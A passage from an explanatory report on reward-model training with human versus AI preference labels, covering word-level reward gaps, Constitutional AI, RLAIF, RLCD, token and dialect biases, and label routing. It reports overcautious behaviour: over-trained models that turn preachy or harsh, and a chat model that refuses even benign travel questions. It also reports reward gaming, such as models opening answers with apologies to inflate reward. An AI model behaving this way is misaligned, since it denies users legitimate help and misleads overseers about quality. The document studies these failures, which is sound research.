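| Dataset | In chosen answers | In rejected answers | p | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 616 | 779 | 44% | −0.23 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated | 317 | 238 | 57% | +0.29 |

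Both gaps are small, but reinforcement learning can magnify them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained chat models at Google to maximise this quantity:

(1 − β)·reward − β·(distance from the starting model)

They set β to 0.05. In theory, the best possible chat model under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(19 × reward), because 0.95/0.05 = 19, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The HH-RLHF gap would make an answer with a harmful word about 87 times less likely relative to an otherwise identical answer without one, while the UltraFeedback gap would make it about 230 times more likely.

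Developers stop training long before this limit, so a model trained on UltraFeedback is unlikely to use harmful words 230 times as often. Another reason to treat the calculation as only an illustration is that its totals count words rather than pairs. Hauptvogel and colleagues' keyword rule for HH-RLHF counts each pair once, and its accuracy of 57.8% gives a gap of −0.31 for the answer with more harmful words. There is no such per-pair figure for UltraFeedback.

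The larger problem is that a real reward model scores the whole answer, so it may learn to reward length or detail and learn nothing about the wording.

Harm itself seems to affect reward models' scores much more than these word gaps suggest. Revel and colleagues found that, after training on HH-RLHF, a reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text with otherwise the same features. Before training, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.09-point gap gives the higher-scoring text an 89% chance of being preferred, while a 0.23-point gap gives it a 56% chance. But GPT-4 Turbo labeled which texts were harmless, so the 2.09 partly reflects how it classified harm.

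Training raised the reward model's agreement with the human raters' labels from 57% to 74% of pairs, but in about 8% of pairs the model went from agreeing with the raters to disagreeing.

### Constitutional AI and its over-trained models

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 experiment, used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. It had four steps:

1. A model that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, then criticised and rewrote its answers. Anthropic trained a second model on the rewritten answers.
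2. The second model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge compared them under one of the principles.
3. Anthropic trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI-labelled pairs, together with about 135,000 human-labelled pairs on helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained the second model to score well with the reward model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels, and about as helpful. The new models were also less evasive and tended to explain their objections to harmful requests. The older models had learned to dodge such requests because crowdworkers often rewarded evasive answers.

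That comparison may make the AI labels look slightly better than they are. In the new test, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful objection to an evasive reply, but the raters who produced the older labels did not have that instruction. The AI-trained models also benefited from the rewriting step, so their results are not due to the labels alone.

With too much training, the models became harsh with users who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases of comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. The reward model presumably gave high scores to answers that condemned harm or sounded caring, and the chat model learned to do both whether or not it suited the conversation.

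Anthropic reworded some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, and used many principles rather than one. A judge that reasoned before choosing usually put nearly all its probability on one answer, so Anthropic also limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This could help because, under the formula for g, a 99% label pulls the reward gap towards 4.6, but a 60% label pulls it only towards 0.41.

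### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues came much closer than Constitutional AI to isolating the effect of the labels. They took more than 40,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and relabeled them with PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023. They gave the model each pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

One reward model was trained on the original human labels and another on the AI labels. Each was then used to train a copy of the same small chat model. People who had not seen the labels rated each answer from the trained chat models as harmless or harmful, with three raters per answer.

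| Chat model | Harmless answers | Harmless, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 64% |
| Trained with human labels (RLHF) | 76% | 78% |
| Trained with AI labels (RLAIF) | 88% | 91% |

Training with human labels cut the share of harmful answers from 36% to 24%, and training with AI labels cut it to 12%. Yet the AI judge agreed with the human labels on only 69% to 72% of a sample of the pairs, depending on its prompt. The reward model trained on AI labels also predicted new human labels slightly less accurately than the one trained on human labels (69.7% compared with 72.1%).

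This is the best evidence that AI labels can make a model less harmful than human labels do. Its main weakness is that raters judged these answers only on harmlessness. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%, and the study does not show how much helpfulness the RLAIF model lost. In a separate helpfulness experiment, people preferred RLAIF answers to the starting model's 63% of the time and RLHF answers 64% of the time, but those models had learned from helpfulness labels.

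A second result from the same study suggests that accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues compared labels from a judge given a simple prompt with labels from a judge that was given detailed instructions and reasoned before answering. The reward model trained on the simple judge's labels matched people more often, at 77.9% compared with 74.2%. But people preferred the summaries from the chat model trained with the less accurate reward model.

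### Labels that were worse than guessing

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method with weaker judges, the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. The judges compared answers using Constitutional AI's principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on each judge's labels. They tested the reward models on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

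| Judge | Agreement with people, no examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7% | 57.0% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so only the larger judge with examples produced a reward model that did better than chance. The 35.6% is stranger than a score near 50%, because that reward model had learned something useful but applied it backwards. Reversing all its choices would have given 64.4%.

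One possible reason is the word "harmful" in the rubric, which Yang and colleagues suggest may push a small model towards the worse answer even when it is asked which answer is "less harmful". Parts of the principles also included helpfulness as a criterion, which can favour an answer that assists with a harmful request.

RLCD needs no judge. The model answers each prompt twice, once after a hint such as "harmless response" and once after "harmful response", and the answer given after the harmless hint is automatically labeled as preferred. Reward models trained on these pairs matched human preferences 52.4% of the time with the 7B model and 55.9% with the 30B one. Both figures are above the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much.

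The smaller judge's labels did little to make a chat model safer. The larger judge's labels, even without examples, seem to have worked better than the 45.7% figure would suggest. Human raters compared models in pairs, with each pair's scores adding up to nine. On harmlessness, the 30B version of RLCD beat the untrained model by 5.59 to 3.41, but beat the model trained on the 30B judge's labels by only 4.71 to 4.29. The model trained on AI labels was therefore probably less harmful than the untrained one, although this comparison is indirect.

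Adding examples produced the labels that agreed best with people, but the chat model trained on them was nearly useless. When a user asked which bolt cutters would open someone else's shed, the model apologised, said it wasn't sure how to help and offered to ask some questions. It gave almost the same reply to a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta. GPT-4 still preferred this model's answers to RLCD's on harmlessness, by 57.9% to 42.1%, but preferred RLCD's on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues suspect the model became so unhelpful because the examples dealt only with harmlessness.

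RLCD had a milder version of the same problem. In early trials, the chat model learned to open most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so the researchers removed many references to politeness from the hints. AI judges often rate an answer as safer merely because it begins with an apology, and a chat model can easily learn this during training.

### How a judge that disagrees with people can still reduce harm

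Labels that often contradict people can still produce answers that people find less harmful, partly because human raters make mistakes too. Suppose a judge picks the less harmful answer 90% of the time, a human rater does so 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 67.5% of pairs and both are wrong on 2.5%, so they agree on only 70%, even though the judge is much more accurate than the rater. Agreement in Lee and colleagues' study was close to this level.

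But the rater and the AI judge would also agree 70% of the time if the rater were right 90% of the time and the judge 75%, so their agreement rate alone can't show which is better. The harmlessness of the finished models is evidence that the AI judge is better, as long as refusals don't explain the result.

Random mistakes can also shrink the reward gap without reversing it. If a judge picks the less harmful answer in 70% of pairs and errs at random in the rest, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of less harmful answers. A perfect judge would produce a larger gap in the same direction. Disagreements also matter little when both answers are equally safe, as Lee and colleagues found for many answers in their harmlessness task. A model learns hardly anything about harm from a wrong label on such a pair.

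Neither argument works for a reward model that agrees with people less than half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the human labels may contain errors or biases. Another possibility is that the judge is right about the kind of answer that the chat model ends up writing. Take 100 invented pairs:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| One answer refuses a harmful request | 20 | 18 |
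| Both answers engage with the request | 80 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The judge is worse than chance overall, but it reliably rewards refusals of harmful requests. A chat model can therefore raise its score by refusing more often. Once it does, the judge's poor choices between answers that engage with the request hardly matter. The trained model would be less harmful and probably more evasive.

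AI judges choose ethical refusals more often than Arena voters do, which is a reason to expect over-refusal from models trained on AI labels. The collapsed LLaMA model fits that expectation. But human labels can also cause over-refusal, as they did in the evasive models that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' choices. Researchers could find out which labels cause more of it by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment and also giving both finished models harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Counting the swear words in the answers would show whether the two sets of labels also lead models to use harmful wording differently.

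### What reward models absorb about single words

A reward model can score any text, even a single word, so researchers can measure how it rates individual words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including parts of words, emoji and computer code.

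One small model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gave scores above 4 to "love" and "wonder". It gave some of its lowest scores, around −9, to slurs, an obscenity, "Hitler", "massacres" and "ransomware". It scored "blacks" and, more puzzlingly, "pathologist" about as low. Another model from the same developer, built on Llama 3.2, gave most of its lowest scores to pieces of code, but gave its second-lowest to "homosexuals".

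The low score for "massacres" is not a concern, because it is a bad answer to the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead, the ten models on average gave negative words higher scores. Reward models' scores evidently depend partly on the question, not just on a fixed penalty for each unpleasant word.

The low scores for identity terms are harder to justify. "Homosexuals" is an odd answer to the question, but so is almost everything else in the vocabulary, and thousands of meaningless fragments scored higher. Christian and colleagues think such terms appeared disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the models learned to penalise the terms along with the abuse. If so, when raters rejected insults aimed at gay people, the reward model learned to give lower scores to mentions of gay people in general.

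The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training data. It also found that models built on the same base model had similar rankings, even after accounting for their performance on a standard test. Some of the dislike may therefore come from the text used to train the base models. The study did not compare reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels, so it doesn't show which labels cause more of the dislike.

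They also found that in eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with a word's emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. The models separated good answers from slightly better ones more sharply than bad answers from terrible ones. This matters for harmlessness because a chat model that is already writing poor answers would get only a weak signal about which is worst.

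### Dialect in words and in context

A reward model can also give text a lower score because of its dialect. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, a speaker may leave out "is". Non-speakers often hear the dialect as rude, and toxicity classifiers have flagged it too often.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used programs to rewrite 1,843 test questions and their answers in this dialect, then checked whether 17 reward models still preferred the correct answer. Accuracy fell in all 17, by an average of four percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 12. In one test question, the user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. One model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer giving the PIN as "1234" when both the question and the answers were in dialect.

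All 17 models also scored mainstream answers higher than the rewritten ones, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Part of this gap may be due to clumsy rewriting, since a reward model might reasonably give clumsy text a lower score. In an earlier test of one of the rewriting programs, readers rated the naturalness of its output at only 3.01 out of 5.

Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly dialect tweets paired with mainstream translations. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference. Reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt, so this test also has limitations. Still, the results make it hard to claim that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

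One of the 17 models was trained on UltraFeedback's averaged ratings, so it shows what a model can learn from GPT-4's labels. Its accuracy fell by six points, near the top of the models' range of one to seven. It strongly preferred mainstream English in the machine-written pairs but had no significant preference in the human-written ones. The other models showed much the same pattern, so AI labels don't seem to be a special cause of the pattern.

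The result is different again for single words. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) used Christian and colleagues' question on ten reward models and compared tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average. A word list of dialect terms would therefore suggest that reward models favour dialects, although "lil" and "Calculate" also differ in meaning, and neither answers the question well.

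Yang then gave the models whole reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English (another name for the dialect), with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem. The table shows the average reward for the standard version minus the average for the dialect version.

| Type of problem | Difference in reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
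| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The models favoured standard English for algorithms and the dialect for logic and planning, but all the effects were small. One reward model's preference reversed when its developer started from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model. Yang concludes that the bias depends on context rather than on particular words.

Even a consistent difference here would not necessarily change what a chat model writes, because the dialect was in the user's question and training compares answers to the same question. If every answer to a dialect question loses 0.4 points, their ranking stays the same. Mire and colleagues' tests matter more for training because in them the ranking of two answers changed with the dialect. For harmful wording, both studies are a reason to distrust scores for isolated words, whether the scores look alarming or reassuring.

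### Better labels before training

The easiest remedy is to improve the labels. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) began with a basic version of RLAIF at the Chinese company Tencent, using ChatGPT as the judge. People preferred the trained model's answers to the old model's in 58% of comparisons, but the share of answers that fully met the evaluators' standards fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The answers were more detailed and better presented but also more often wrong, because ChatGPT rewarded presentation and often missed errors. Its choices matched people's on 78% of open questions but only 48% of multiple-choice ones.

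Their remedy, hybrid labelling, does not mix human and AI labellers, despite its name. It uses different AI procedures for different prompts:

- For maths and multiple-choice questions, the judge first checks each final answer against a known solution, and only then compares the reasoning in the correct answers.
- For harmful prompts, GPT-4 looks for cases where the chat model gave a harmful answer. The chat model then rewrites that answer to be harmless, and the two versions make a pair whose label is known in advance.

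About 14,000 harmful prompts yielded 1,000 such pairs. This uses labels efficiently, because a model learns little from prompts it already refuses.

| Model | Lowest toxicity | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.84% | 62.9% |
| Basic AI labels | 0.61% | 58.3% |
| Hybrid AI labels | 0.31% | 65.0% |

Without the new harmlessness pairs, toxicity fell only to 0.61%, so those pairs probably caused the further fall. However, the percentages represent small counts. Of the 6,500 prompts in the toxicity test, about 120 got toxic answers before training, 40 with basic labels and 20 with hybrid ones. An automatic classifier counted these answers, with the usual risk that it reacted to words instead of harm. Li and colleagues measured satisfaction on just 240 prompts, where hybrid labelling gained five satisfactory answers and basic labelling lost eleven. The loss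 is more convincing than the gain, because the average score on four standard tests also fell with basic labels, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. Maths scores improved somewhat, though.

Developers can also correct existing labels, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed 1,000 Arena votes against refusals. The gap formula helps explain how so few labels could raise their reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. Suppose 5,000 pairs contain one refusal each, and the refusal wins 35% of the time, roughly as in the Arena data. That gives 1,750 wins and 3,250 losses, a reward gap of −0.62. Each reversal removes a loss and adds a win, so reversing 1,000 losses gives 2,750 wins and 2,250 losses, and the gap becomes +0.20.

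The refusal feature was also strongest in the reversed pairs, which probably made them unusually influential. But at 46.2% accuracy, the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Someone also has to decide which votes to overrule, and votes about refusing to write black comedy are poor candidates.

### Dividing the pairs between people and AI judges

Another option is routing, which sends some pairs to an AI judge and the rest to people. This makes sense because ChatGPT's accuracy varies widely between kinds of question and AI labels are much cheaper. Li and colleagues paid about 0.32 yuan for AI labels on a prompt with nine answers, but 6.3 yuan for people to compare a single pair.

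Adding AI labels to human ones may achieve little. When Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant. Routing is more selective because it uses each labeller only where that labeller is likely to be right.

A simple rule would be to show the judge every pair in both orders and send a pair to people if the verdict changes. For 18% of pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, so its choice of summary changed with the order. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs where it is consistent and 50% of the others, and people are right 75% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, the judge alone would label about 83 correctly. Sending the 18 inconsistent pairs to people would raise this to about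 87 and require 18 human labels instead of 100.

This rule would not catch confident mistakes. A judge that always prefers an apology will choose the apologetic answer whichever order the two answers appear in, so no person will review the pair. People would also need to check a random sample of the judge's consistent verdicts, or pairs with a feature known to mislead it.

Harmful wording could be one such feature. A program would count the listed words in each answer and, whenever the counts differ, send the pair to people to choose between the answers. The counts differed in 4.4% of HH-RLHF pairs. At that rate, a dataset of 64,000 pairs would need about 2,800 human labels, which would cost $2,800 or more by Lambert's estimate. The rate would probably be higher in UltraFeedback, where answers are longer. The developer would also have to choose the raters and their instructions carefully,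 because Arena voters and crowdworkers looking for harm would label many of these pairs in opposite ways.
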